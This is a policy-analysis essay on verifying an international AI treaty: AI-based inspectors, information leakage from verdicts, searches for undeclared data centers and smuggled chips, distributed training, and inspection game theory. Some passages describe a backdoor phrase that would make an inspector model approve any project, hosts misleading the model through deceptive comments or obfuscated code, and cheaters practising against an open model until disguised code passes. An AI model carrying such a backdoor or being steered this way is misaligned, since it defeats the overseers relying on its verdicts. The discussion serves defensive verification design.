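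The system ran on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, so its users have to trust both companies. Beijing would probably refuse to, and Washington would object in the same way to Huawei chips. Running a model on encrypted data removes the need for this trust, but Duddu and He report that it takes hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of a word). At 200 seconds per token, a 500-word report would take more than a day to write. Protected hardware adds less than 7 percent to the normal running time.

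Shumailov and colleagues also imagine a machine that would require less trust in its maker. Inspectors would X-ray its circuits and compare them with the blueprints. A metal enclosure would block radio signals, and the memory would lose its contents when the power went off. Nobody has built this machine. If somebody did, the governments could order twenty copies and each take some apart. If one side had tampered with ten copies, and the other side opened five at random, the side opening them would have a 98 percent chance of picking at least one bad copy, though it might not recognize the tampering.

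Next, the host supplies the records. Cankaya and colleagues designed network devices that fingerprint data as it crosses the cable, and they describe the fingerprints as raw evidence for a later compliance check. An AI inspector could carry out that check. Before reading a file, it would compare the file with its fingerprint.

The order in which the model reads files could also show the host what raised suspicion. If the host saw the model return repeatedly to one folder, the host could hide that material better next time. When Duddu and He's system searches a database, it reads every record in a fixed order, whatever the question, so an observer cannot tell which records mattered.

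After the machine releases its verdict, someone cuts the power to erase everything else on it. Erasure protects the host but also destroys evidence that the governments would need in a dispute. A sensible compromise would be for the host to keep the records and both sides to keep the signed hashes, so that they could run the same model on the same files again.

### What a verdict gives away

If fifty sites each release one yes-or-no verdict a month, the inspecting state receives 600 bits a year, or 75 bytes, about one line of text. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, contains 8 trillion bits, so copying it through the verdicts would take about 13 billion years.

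The true amount of information is smaller still, because most verdicts are predictable. If a verdict is "no" with probability p, it carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

If 1 percent of verdicts are "no", each carries about 0.08 bits, and a year's worth carries about 48.

A written report releases much more information. At 3,000 characters of eight bits each, 600 reports a year would release at most 14.4 million bits. That is a tiny fraction of a model's size, but a few pages are enough to explain a new training method. A form with ten fixed yes-or-no boxes would limit the total to 6,000 bits a year.

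The timing of an answer can also carry information. Duddu and He noticed that an observer could infer an answer's length from the time the model took to write it, so they made the model always produce the same number of tokens. If a verdict could arrive at any of 1,000 distinguishable moments, its timing could add about ten bits to the one the parties had agreed on. Releasing every verdict at a fixed hour would prevent this leak.

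The number of bits is a poor measure of their value, though. A common type of encryption key is 256 bits long, so a year of verdicts could contain two such keys. To leak one, the machine would have to give verdicts unrelated to the facts. About half would be "no", and an honest host would quickly notice.

A government could extract secrets less conspicuously by asking a series of questions. If a training run is known to have used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ operations, seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions could narrow the estimate to a range about 7 percent wide. The governments should therefore fix the questions in the treaty and change them only by consent.

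Even a single answer can give a government valuable information. Shumailov and colleagues begin with an old cryptography puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. Two governments could compare their AI compute in the same way, using ordinary cryptography and no AI model. Each would learn only which of them has more, but the one that learned it was behind might decide that it had to sabotage its rival soon.

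Inspections raise the same problem. A single "no" is enough to identify one site out of fifty, which takes less than six bits of information. Supporters of MAIM would want the inspecting state to have this information, but the host would have to accept that the system exists partly to show a rival which building to sabotage.

### Who built it, and can a host mislead it?

A state that trained the inspector could have given it a backdoor, such as a phrase that makes the model approve any project whose files contain it. Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has vetted the model and found no known backdoors, which leaves the hardest part unsolved. Both sides can examine an open model, but Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that a cheater can also download it and practice until its disguised code passes.

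The governments could instead divide the work, with the host building a simple filter and the inspecting state supplying the model, which the host would never see. Because the filter would pass only "yes" or "no", it would limit what could leak, whoever made the model. But the inspecting state could rig the model to output "no" and use the verdict as a pretext for sabotage.

Requiring a second model, from a third country, to agree before a site is flagged would reduce false alarms but let more violations through. If each model misses 20 percent of violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of innocent sites, and their errors are independent, requiring both to agree cuts the false alarm rate to 0.04 percent but raises the miss rate to 36 percent.

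A host could also try to mislead the model through the records, with comments that describe a forbidden run as routine or code that is deliberately hard to follow. Duddu and He tested their system with automated attacks. They trained the model to resist them, then added a second model to check each answer for secrets and rewrite it if necessary, and they report negligible leakage. But the attacks were designed to extract secrets, and a cheating host would instead want the model to reach a wrong verdict. Duddu and He also used models with only 7 to 9 billion weights.

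There is little evidence on how well AI systems audit for arms control. Shumailov and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, on a thousand puzzles that required checking whether any two neighboring points in a network had the same color. It was right 35 percent of the time and recognized only 14 percent of the correct colorings. If a correct coloring had represented compliance, an inspector with this error rate would have failed honest states in 86 percent of their inspections. Models have improved greatly since early 2025, so the score is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

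The model succeeded more often when asked to write a program that checked the coloring, and this result may prove more useful. An AI inspector could likewise write an ordinary program to compare, say, the logs with the declared size of a run. Engineers from both governments could read the program before running it, so nobody would have to trust the model's judgment. This would not work for a vaguer question, such as whether people still direct a company's research.

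Ansari describes a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level includes surprise inspections, destructive tests of hardware samples and monitoring designed to catch active deception. An inspector of a rival government's project would need the top level, because it could not assume that the host was honest. The scale's designers judged the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

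An AI inspector can judge only the records it receives. If a company kept a forbidden project on a separate machine and handed over everything else, even a perfect inspector would approve the company. Kimpson's power monitor similarly failed without raising an alarm when hidden training had contaminated its reference recording. Inspectors could occasionally give the AI system a mock violation to test whether it still responds, but this would not show whether the records are complete.

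### Acting on an unexplained verdict

With 600 verdicts a year and a 1 percent false alarm rate, about six compliant sites would fail inspection each year. If the inspector also caught one real violation a year, six of the seven alarms would be false. Even at a 0.1 percent rate, one compliant site would fail about every twenty months.

Under MAIM, a data center that failed inspection could become a target, whereas a failed warhead measurement usually leads to another measurement. The inspecting government would not know the reasons for the AI's verdict, because they would contain the secrets the system protects. Without those reasons, it would find a strike hard to justify to its allies or to itself. A pass might not reassure it either if its own spies' reports contradicted the result.

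A "no" should therefore probably lead to a closer look, beginning with a second run on the same records. The AI could also record its reasons and encrypt them with a key split between the two governments, so that neither could read them alone. A host that refused to unlock them after a second "no" would look guilty, though it might be protecting a trade secret.

Passing verdicts may be more useful than failing ones. The owner of a site that only runs consumer services would give up little by letting a sealed machine read its records, and would have a better chance of avoiding sabotage. The inspecting state would still have to weigh a pass against its other evidence.

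### Jobs that need less trust

AI systems could help inspectors a good deal without judging anything secret. They could pick out images, documents or events for people to examine, as in the first four rows of this table.

| Material | What the AI system would do | How people could check its work |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Flag new buildings and power equipment | Look at the same picture |
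| Sales and power records | Find figures that do not fit a declaration | Read the documents it points to |
| Camera recordings | Find the moments when someone opens a server | Watch those clips on site |
| Alarms from power probes | Group repeats and set aside those with a known cause | Investigate a sample of the ones it set aside |
| Secret code | Decide whether the project complies | They could not, without seeing the code |

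AI systems could save inspectors much of the labor of reviewing camera recordings. A hundred cameras running for 90 days produce 216,000 hours of video, which would take more than a hundred people a year to watch. If software selected a thousandth of it, one inspector could watch the clips in about five and a half weeks. The software might miss something, so inspectors would also need to watch some randomly chosen hours.

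A neutral intermediary could also be useful before any inspections began. In another of Shumailov and colleagues' examples, research groups submit their private project lists and learn only whether they are competing. Governments could submit lists of the projects they would sabotage and learn whether the lists match. This would need no access to data centers, and a mismatch would show that they disagreed about red lines. But either government could exaggerate its resolve by listing projects it would not actually sabotage.

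Starting with such tasks would follow the pattern of nuclear arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Washington and Moscow, for example, inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they inspected long-range ones. Baker also recommended developing inspection methods that protect secrets before governments need them. If two governments spent some years checking an AI system's work on camera recordings, they would have a record of its mistakes to consult before they let an AI system judge code.

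## Searching for undeclared sites

At a declared data center, inspectors have an address, a floor plan and a list of serial numbers, and can work out how many servers to check for a given level of confidence. When they look for an undeclared site, they have no list to sample from. Finding nothing is weak evidence that no site exists unless the search would probably have found one, as nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq.

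### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, the IAEA inspected Iraq's nuclear research center at Tuwaitha twice a year. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that the areas it inspected covered little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq was secretly working toward a bomb, partly in buildings next to the inspected ones. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, mainly blame the rules. The standard agreement covered all nuclear material in a country, but in practice it limited inspectors to certain points in declared facilities and gave them little information about other places.

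After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. In May 1991 a team visited Tarmiya, which Iraq had declared as a transformer factory. The team noticed that the site had needed far more electricity than a transformer factory would use. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. The discs turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium. Veterans of the American wartime bomb program studied pictures of the Tarmiya buildings, and inspectors later confirmed that the site was an enrichment plant. In July Iraq admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium.

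States can also hide a program by dismantling it before others find it. South Africa built seven nuclear devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991, and declared them only in 1993, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2023).

In 1992 the IAEA began to require design information about new plants much earlier. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that widens inspectors' access. *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017) lists its main terms. A state must describe the buildings around its declared nuclear facilities and report related research, manufacturing and exports. Inspectors may ask to visit any location with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for some visits to declared facilities, and may take swipe samples.

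With these powers, the agency can sometimes conclude that it sees no sign of undeclared nuclear activity in a country. It had done so for 72 countries by the end of 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

An AI agreement could copy the short notice and the rule about neighboring buildings, but it would have no equivalent of swipe samples. Enrichment leaves particles that a laboratory can identify after the equipment is removed, while a rack of chips leaves no such trace. An emptied data center would still have oversized power and cooling connections, but these would not show what the owner had computed there.

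### What a building gives away

In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten judge that finding hidden sites is the part of an AI agreement most likely to fail as the compute needed to break the agreement shrinks. They rate three ways of spotting a site from outside.

| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | Nothing from the host |
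| Images from aircraft or drones | Works | Works | Works partly | Fails | Access to the airspace |
| Electricity data | Works | Works partly | Works partly | Fails | Help from utilities |
| Any of these, if the owner hides the site | Works partly | Fails | Fails | Fails | As above |

The main clue in satellite images is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters. That much heat usually requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-meter container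 with ordinary air conditioning.

The 10,000 figure rests on one open study, in which software classified satellite pictures of buildings. The software detected every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and none below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But false alarms would multiply as the search moved to smaller buildings. The United States has roughly six million commercial buildings, so a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent would flag about 6,000 harmless buildings.

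Thermal images add evidence that a building is in use. Ten megawatts of heat spread over 2,000 square meters is about five times the power of full sunlight on the same area. Cooling towers shed most of that heat by evaporation, though, so they look cooler than their heat output would suggest. A factory or a bitcoin mine can look just as warm as a data center.

**Overflights.** Aircraft can photograph a building from the side and in finer detail than satellites can. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed planes carrying agreed sensors over each other's whole territory. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, and China never joined.

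A new version of the treaty would need sharper cameras and much shorter notice to find data centers that satellites miss. The treaty limited cameras to a resolution of 30 centimeters, which the best commercial satellites now match. It also required 72 hours' notice, enough time for an owner to shut the chips down and let the building cool. Idling 1,000 chips for twelve hours would cost only about $24,000.

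Electricity records can help find undeclared data centers, which draw power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, so the records can only narrow the search, as the power supply at Tarmiya did. An owner can also avoid the grid by generating power on site. The records are therefore most useful when another source has already raised a suspicion, for example about a small warehouse with a ten-megawatt connection.

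Signals intelligence and ground sensors have narrower uses. The heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the site's own network, which the owner can cut off from the internet. Seismic sensors might pick up underground cooling machinery, but someone would have to place them nearby.

### Counting the chips that are missing

Inspectors can also look for chips that are not at any declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million advanced AI chips (probably counted in H100-equivalents). Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of small and unknown owners.

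Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They take this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose because a million H100s in one place would draw about 1.2 gigawatts, which would be nearly impossible to hide, so the missing chips are almost certainly scattered. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is.

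Chips can leave the records through smuggling. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total compute and would fill six or seven sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents each. The interval corresponds to a range from just under three such sites to sixteen.

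Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It added up the chips reported in indictments and the news as having left legal channels, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total by assuming that roughly a quarter of such diversion becomes public. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each might sell. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

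Two alleged schemes make up nearly nine tenths of the 282,000. One involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. An inspector would look for this kind of gap. The 50,000 missing chips, mostly of a newer type, would equal about 111,000 H100s, enough for one very large site. But nobody has shown that they reached China, and courts have yet to test most of the allegations.

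Many of the smuggled chips may sit in ordinary commercial data centers that Beijing could declare, so the estimate doesn't show that China has six hidden data centers. Much of the trade runs through small dealers, and Chinese law does not forbid them to sell the chips. But an American inspector could not confirm from export records where the chips are, and would have to decide how many of the 660,000 China's declaration should include. The estimate's range is too wide to help much, because a declaration that listed 300,000 smuggled chips could be complete or could omit more than a million.

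The 660,000 and the million unaccounted for may overlap, so they should not be added together. Both figures also rely on Epoch AI's work, so neither independently confirms the other.

Tracking new chips from the factory would keep the gap from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work today because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors, and only three companies make the high-speed memory those processors use.

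### Tips and surprise visits

People reveal sites that do not show up in images. In September 1991, inspectors acting on intelligence entered two buildings in central Baghdad and found organization charts, payrolls and a progress report on Iraq's bomb. Iraqi officials refused to let them leave a parking lot with the papers, and the standoff lasted three days.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) treats satellite images as a supplement to whistleblowers, interviews and spies. The chance that a whistleblower exposes a site depends more on how many people know about it than on how many chips it has. If each insider had a 1 percent chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, and their choices were independent, a project with 20 insiders would have an 18 percent chance of exposure that year, and one with 200 would have an 87 percent chance. Governments can encourage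 reporting with rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and the Senate has passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, rates whistleblower programs highly effective against private groups but weak against states.

Challenge inspections can detect an undeclared site of any size, because inspectors inside a building can recognize a single rack of AI chips. But they need to know where to go. If an undeclared site of 1,000 chips were in one of 10,000 candidate buildings, twenty random visits in a year would give inspectors a 0.2 percent chance of finding it. Challenge inspections are therefore mainly useful for checking leads from other methods.

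Inspectors also have to be quick. In June 1991, according to the IAEA, Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of two sites and removed material that the chief inspector had ordered them to leave in place. When the team later arrived unannounced at a military camp and was refused entry, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Two colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the enrichment equipment.

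The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets members demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but the host can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors land to let them inside. Removing 10,000 H100s would take about a day. Inspectors can watch the exits while they wait, so the host's best chance to remove the chips is before they reach the site. No member has ever requested one of these inspections. Rahman cites the 18 inspections a year under New START as a precedent for AI, but those covered facilities that the two sides had listed, so they are weak evidence that a great power would open an unlisted building.

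### Training spread over many small sites

A developer might avoid having a large site at all, since newer methods for splitting up a training run can work over an ordinary internet connection. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that this could help developers stay below reporting thresholds by splitting up their compute, and could make training harder to detect and shut down.

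Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate what such a run would cost under MIRI's draft treaty. He limited each site to 16 H100-equivalents and allowed about two years for training. The last column shows the estimated compute a single well-run site would need to train an equally good model.

| Training compute | Number of sites | Hardware cost | Compute for an equally good model at one site |
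|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ operations | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Two sites costing $1.6 million would be enough to exceed the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. At 10²⁵ operations, training across multiple sites costs about three times as much as training at one. Increasing the run from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations raises the cost more than 120-fold, and the resulting model would only match one trained at a single site with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about 4 percent of Grok 4's run.

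These are extrapolations, since the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations and the experiments behind the main efficiency estimates involved at most 16 groups of chips. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough fresh training data, which is generous at the upper end.

Each site would draw about 20 kilowatts and could need less bandwidth than an average American home connection provides. Satellites, power records and traffic monitoring would be nearly useless, so investigators would have to rely on tracing purchases and on human sources. A private company would struggle to hide $441 million of chip purchases, but a government could hide them in a military budget.

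The number of people needed to maintain undeclared sites depends heavily on scale. Meta reported about one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours while training Llama 3.1. At that rate, 34 sites with 16 chips each would together have a failure about every four days, which a few technicians could handle. With 4,706 sites, there would be about 36 failures a day, spread across thousands of addresses. Inspectors who found one site might trace the others. But some training methods can continue after losing sites, so Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time.

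MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) proposes a change to the draft treaty. The original threshold counted only computing speed, so a site could stay under it by using older chips with a lot of memory, which suit distributed training. The proposed rule also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI says this would force a cheater to run five times as many sites and nearly double the cost. Rahman's full paper, from May, puts the cost increase at about 50 percent for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations. Even with 170 sites instead of 34, the project would still be small enough for a state to staff with people it trusted.

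Very small sites matter much less in a standoff than under a strict ceiling, because training on them would take too long. Rahman calculates that, at today's pace, a training run longer than about four and a half months would lose to one that started later with better chips and methods. A two-year run would be far behind by the time it finished. Sites of a few thousand chips would worry a rival more, because satellites can miss them and Rahman finds that costs rise much less steeply when each site can be larger. A hundred sites of 1,000 H100s would need about as many chips as one of the largest campuses, but no single building would stand out.

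### When less compute is enough

All these methods become less useful as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. By the estimate Rahman uses, better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third each year, while the compute that a site of the same power can hold grows about 1.6 times a year.

Suppose that a dangerous ability takes a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents today, and that satellites can find sites above 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. After one year, better methods would cut the requirement to about 33,000, and better hardware would let a 10-megawatt site hold 16,000. After about eighteen months, both figures would be close to 20,000, and a developer could build a system with that ability at a site that satellites might miss. If an agreement slowed progress to the rates Rahman assumes under MIRI's treaty, 50 percent a year for methods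 and 6 percent for hardware, the two figures would take about five years to meet. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether restrictions on AI research could slow the decline in the computing power required.

A standoff could last longer than a ceiling because rivals mainly fear being overtaken, and overtaking the leader will probably still require one of the largest clusters of the time. That would change if a modest amount of compute could start an intelligence recursion.

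Chip tracking depends much less on the size of the site. A chip that inspectors have followed from the factory is unaccounted for whether its owner hides it among 100,000 others or in a shipping container. But tracking would miss chips made before it began, including those smuggled into China by the end of 2025, many of which will work for years. If tracking starts late, inspectors will have to look for more of these chips while each small site is becoming more capable.

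## Setting inspection rates against the incentive to cheat

Inspectors cannot watch every building, and they sometimes miss violations in the ones they inspect. They can still deter cheating if they catch it often enough that it isn't worth the risk. How often that is depends on what a state would gain by cheating and what it would lose if caught.

Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on inspections (Avenhaus 2004, *Applications of Inspection Games*). In their models, the inspector chooses how often to inspect and the inspected party chooses whether to comply, each trying to anticipate the other. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir 1995) surveys the field.

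### Sixteen sites out of fifty

Suppose a state has 50 declared data centers and is considering a forbidden project at one of them. If it complies, its payoff is 0. If it cheats and inspectors miss the project, it gains G. If they catch it, the project stops and the state loses P, which covers all the consequences, such as sanctions or the end of the agreement. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of G to P matters.

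Inspectors visit each site in a given year with probability p, and a visit to the guilty site exposes the project with probability d. They catch the state with probability pd, so cheating is worth on average

(1 − pd) × G − pd × P

Cheating fails to pay when this is negative, which happens when

pd > G / (G + P)

Avenhaus derives an equivalent condition for disarmament treaties in general. With G = 10 and P = 30, the right-hand side is 0.25. If d is 0.8, p must exceed 0.25 / 0.8 = 0.3125, so inspectors have to visit 16 of the 50 sites a year. Catching just over one cheat in four is enough, because a state that stands to lose three times what it could gain must get away with cheating at least three times in four for it to be worthwhile.

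Ten visits a year would catch the cheat with a probability of 16 percent, and cheating would be worth 3.6 on average. The chance of detection rises to about 29 percent over two years and 41 percent (1 − 0.84³) over three. Ten visits a year would therefore deter a project that has to stay hidden for two years before it yields a benefit, but not one that yields a benefit within a year. They would also deter a project that needs two of the 50 sites at once, which inspectors would catch about 30 percent of the time.

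The cheat can affect d by choosing a disguise. In 2025, Moon, Vedula and colleagues at RAND built a game-theoretic model of compute governance that accounts for gaps in detection. According to Ansari, they suggest recognizing AI work by the share of a chip's instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations, the paired multiplications and additions that make up most of a neural network's arithmetic. They also note that checks on cloud customers' identities do not depend on a compute threshold. An owner could try to defeat the instruction test by padding a forbidden run with other work, so inspectors should set p for the disguise they are worst at detecting. If that disguise lowered d to 0.48, the worst result Gargiulo and Kulp got for an unfamiliar disguise, inspectors would need to visit 27 sites.

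Counting honesty as worth 0 also assumes that the state trusts its rival. Suppose it sees a 25 percent chance that the rival is cheating, in which case it would lose 20 by staying honest. Honesty is then worth −5, pd has to exceed 15/40, and the inspectors need 24 visits instead of 16. Inspections of the rival would reduce that fear, so inspecting each side reduces the number of visits needed to deter the other.

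### Why a fixed quota can run out

In 1962 Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, analyzed an inspector who has fewer visits than there are periods in which the other side could cheat. His payoffs were simpler than the ones above, but those show the same problem. Suppose there is one site, the year is divided into two halves, and inspectors may visit only once but always expose a violation that is under way when they arrive.

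Whichever half of the year the inspectors choose for their visit, the state can cheat safely in the other. The inspectors' best strategy is to visit in the first half with a probability of 20 percent. A state that cheats at once then expects 10 − 40 × 0.2 = 2. A state that waits also expects 2, because it has a 20 percent chance of seeing the visit used up and then gaining 10 by cheating. Both options are better for the state than being honest all year.

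If the inspectors instead decide at random at the start of each half-year, with a 26 percent chance of a visit whatever happened before, cheating loses money in both halves. They make about half a visit a year on average, fewer than under the quota, though they would occasionally need two in one year.

An agreement would therefore work better if it fixed the odds of a visit rather than the number of visits. Under the annual quotas that Washington and Moscow argued over in 1963, once the year's last inspection was over, a secret test would have been safe until January. With 50 data centers, inspectors could hold a new random draw every month to decide which ones to visit.

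### Inspectors who stop looking

Inspections take money and goodwill, so the inspecting state may be tempted to skip them. Suppose it loses 0.1 on each visit, 200 on a violation it misses and 75 on one it catches in time. Each catch then saves it 125. If the other state cheats with probability q in a given year, one more visit has a q × (1/50) × 0.8 chance of catching the violation. The visit saves 2q on average, so it is worthwhile only if q is above 0.05.

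This produces a balance, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium. If the state cheated in more than 5 percent of years, the inspectors would visit more and cheating would stop paying. If it cheated in fewer, they would visit less and cheating would pay again. At the balance point the inspectors visit 15.6 sites a year on average and the state cheats in one year out of twenty. In general,

p = G / (d × (G + P)) and q = K / (d × S)

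where K is the cost of visiting every site and S is what the inspecting state saves by catching a violation.

The penalty P appears only in the formula for p. If the penalty rises from 30 to 90, the inspectors cut their visits to 6.25 a year, the chance of detecting a given violation falls from 25 to 10 percent, and the state still cheats in one year out of twenty. Cheaper visits do reduce cheating in this model, since halving their cost halves q. This is a reason to value cameras and AI tools that save inspectors' time, even if penalties stay the same.

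The result depends on who benefits from the penalty. Avenhaus models ticket checks on public transport in Munich as a game. Because the transport company keeps the fines, the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, and a heavier fine therefore does reduce cheating. An AI agreement could imitate this by releasing a state from its own limits once it proved a violation, but that would also give the state a reason to allege violations that had not happened.

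Real parties may never reach the balance point. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar game in which one AI model answers questions and another decides whether to audit the answers. A heavier penalty again lowers the audit rate, and the two models generally do not drift toward the mixed equilibrium as they learn. The paper is about training AI models, so it offers only an analogy for treaties, but a similar cycle could arise there. After ten years of clean reports, a legislature might cut the inspection budget, which would make cheating attractive.

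### Announcing the rate in advance

The inspecting state can escape this cycle by announcing an inspection strategy and keeping to it. Michael Maschler showed in the 1960s that this can serve an inspector better than deciding afresh each time. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call this approach leadership. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) uses the same principle. The inspector tells the other side its procedures, and under reasonable assumptions the other side's best reply is to obey.

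With the numbers above, an inspecting state that commits to 16 visits pays 1.6 a year and faces no cheating. Without the commitment, its expected loss is 0.05 × 200 = 10 a year. Commitment also makes heavy penalties useful, because with P at 90, seven announced visits are enough to prevent cheating, which saves the inspecting state money.

The inspecting state should announce the inspection rate but choose the sites at random. Keeping to that rate is harder, because a state that expects honesty has a strong incentive to save the 1.6 by skipping inspections. A treaty can help by fixing the rate, funding a permanent inspection agency several years ahead, and letting both governments watch the random draw of sites. The predicted 5 percent of years with cheating should not be taken as a forecast, because, as *Inspector Leadership*, a textbook chapter on the subject, points out, inspected parties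 behave legally in the vast majority of cases.

Committing to an inspection plan matters more when false alarms are possible. Avenhaus shows that if false alarms leave the inspector worse off, constant honesty is not stable without such a commitment, because an inspector that expected honesty would stop checking. Honesty becomes stable if the inspector always checks and announces in advance how sensitive its test will be. The inspector's best choice is then the lowest false alarm rate that still deters cheating.

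False accusations might make an honest state prefer not to sign. If 1 percent of visits to innocent sites led to a false accusation and the full penalty followed automatically, an honest state that received 16 visits a year would be punished in about 15 percent of years and lose an average of 4.5 a year.

### When the prize is superintelligence

Suppose that sole control of superintelligence is worth 1,000 on the scale used so far and the penalty stays at 30. Inspectors would have to catch 97 percent of cheats, which requires a p of 1.21 when d is 0.8. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, visiting every site once a year would not be enough.

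The condition is stricter still if a cheating state keeps what it gained. It might copy the finished model's weights before the inspectors arrive, and its engineers would still know any new training method after the state was penalized. Cheating is then worth G − pd × P, so deterrence requires pd > G / P, which cannot hold once G is as large as P. The table applies both conditions with P = 30, d = 0.8 and 50 sites.

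| G | Detection needed if the caught cheat loses its gain | Visits a year | Detection needed if it keeps its gain | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 16 | 33% | 21 |
| 30 | 50% | 32 | Over 100% | Impossible |
| 100 | 77% | 49 | Over 100% | Impossible |
| 1,000 | 97% | More than one per site | Over 100% | Impossible |

Three visits a year to every site would raise the chance of detection to 99 percent if the inspectors' mistakes were independent. That would be enough to deter cheating for even the largest prize, provided the cheat loses it when caught. The mistakes probably would not be independent, because a disguise that fools one team is likely to fool the next. Larger penalties would also help. With one visit to every site, a penalty above 250 would deter a cheat who would gain 1,000 but lose it if caught.

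The high stakes claimed for superintelligence may also raise the penalty for cheating. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing, argues that states would value a treaty on superintelligence so much that they would probably accept a fairly high risk of exposing secrets to get one. Such a state would lose a great deal if its own cheating ended the treaty, and P should include this loss. Verification itself adds nothing to the penalty. The same paper observes that verification does not change the payoffs, and that each side would still defect if the other did.

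A state also cannot be sure that its secret project would work. If superintelligence is worth 1,000 but the project has a 5 percent chance of producing it, the gamble is worth 50. If there is also a 2 percent chance that the state loses control of the system, and it values that loss at 2,000, the expected loss is 40. G is then back to 10, and 16 visits are enough. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, extends a game of the race to artificial general intelligence in a similar direction and finds that adding such risks could create conditions for cooperation.

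This is only moderately reassuring, because a government decides whether to cheat based on its own estimate of the odds. If its leaders put their chance of success at 20 percent and the other numbers stayed the same, G would be 160 and the required p would again be above 1. Inspectors cannot observe that estimate, so negotiators would have to set the inspection rate for the most optimistic government they think plausible.

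G can also rise after the treaty is signed. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that controls on dangerous AI abilities can weaken even when policy stays the same, because the abilities become cheaper to acquire. If a secret project would bring in 15 and cost 5, its owner gains 10. If the cost falls to 1, the owner gains 14, and the number of visits needed rises from 16 to 20.

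### Catching the project before it pays

In all these calculations, the state collects its gain at the end of the year. Avenhaus also analyzes a game in which the gain grows for as long as the violation stays hidden. A thorough inspection at the end of the year finds any violation, and one lighter visit during the year finds it with probability d. If false alarms are ignored, the inspector should make the lighter visit after a fraction d / (1 + d) of the year, which for d = 0.8 is about day 162.

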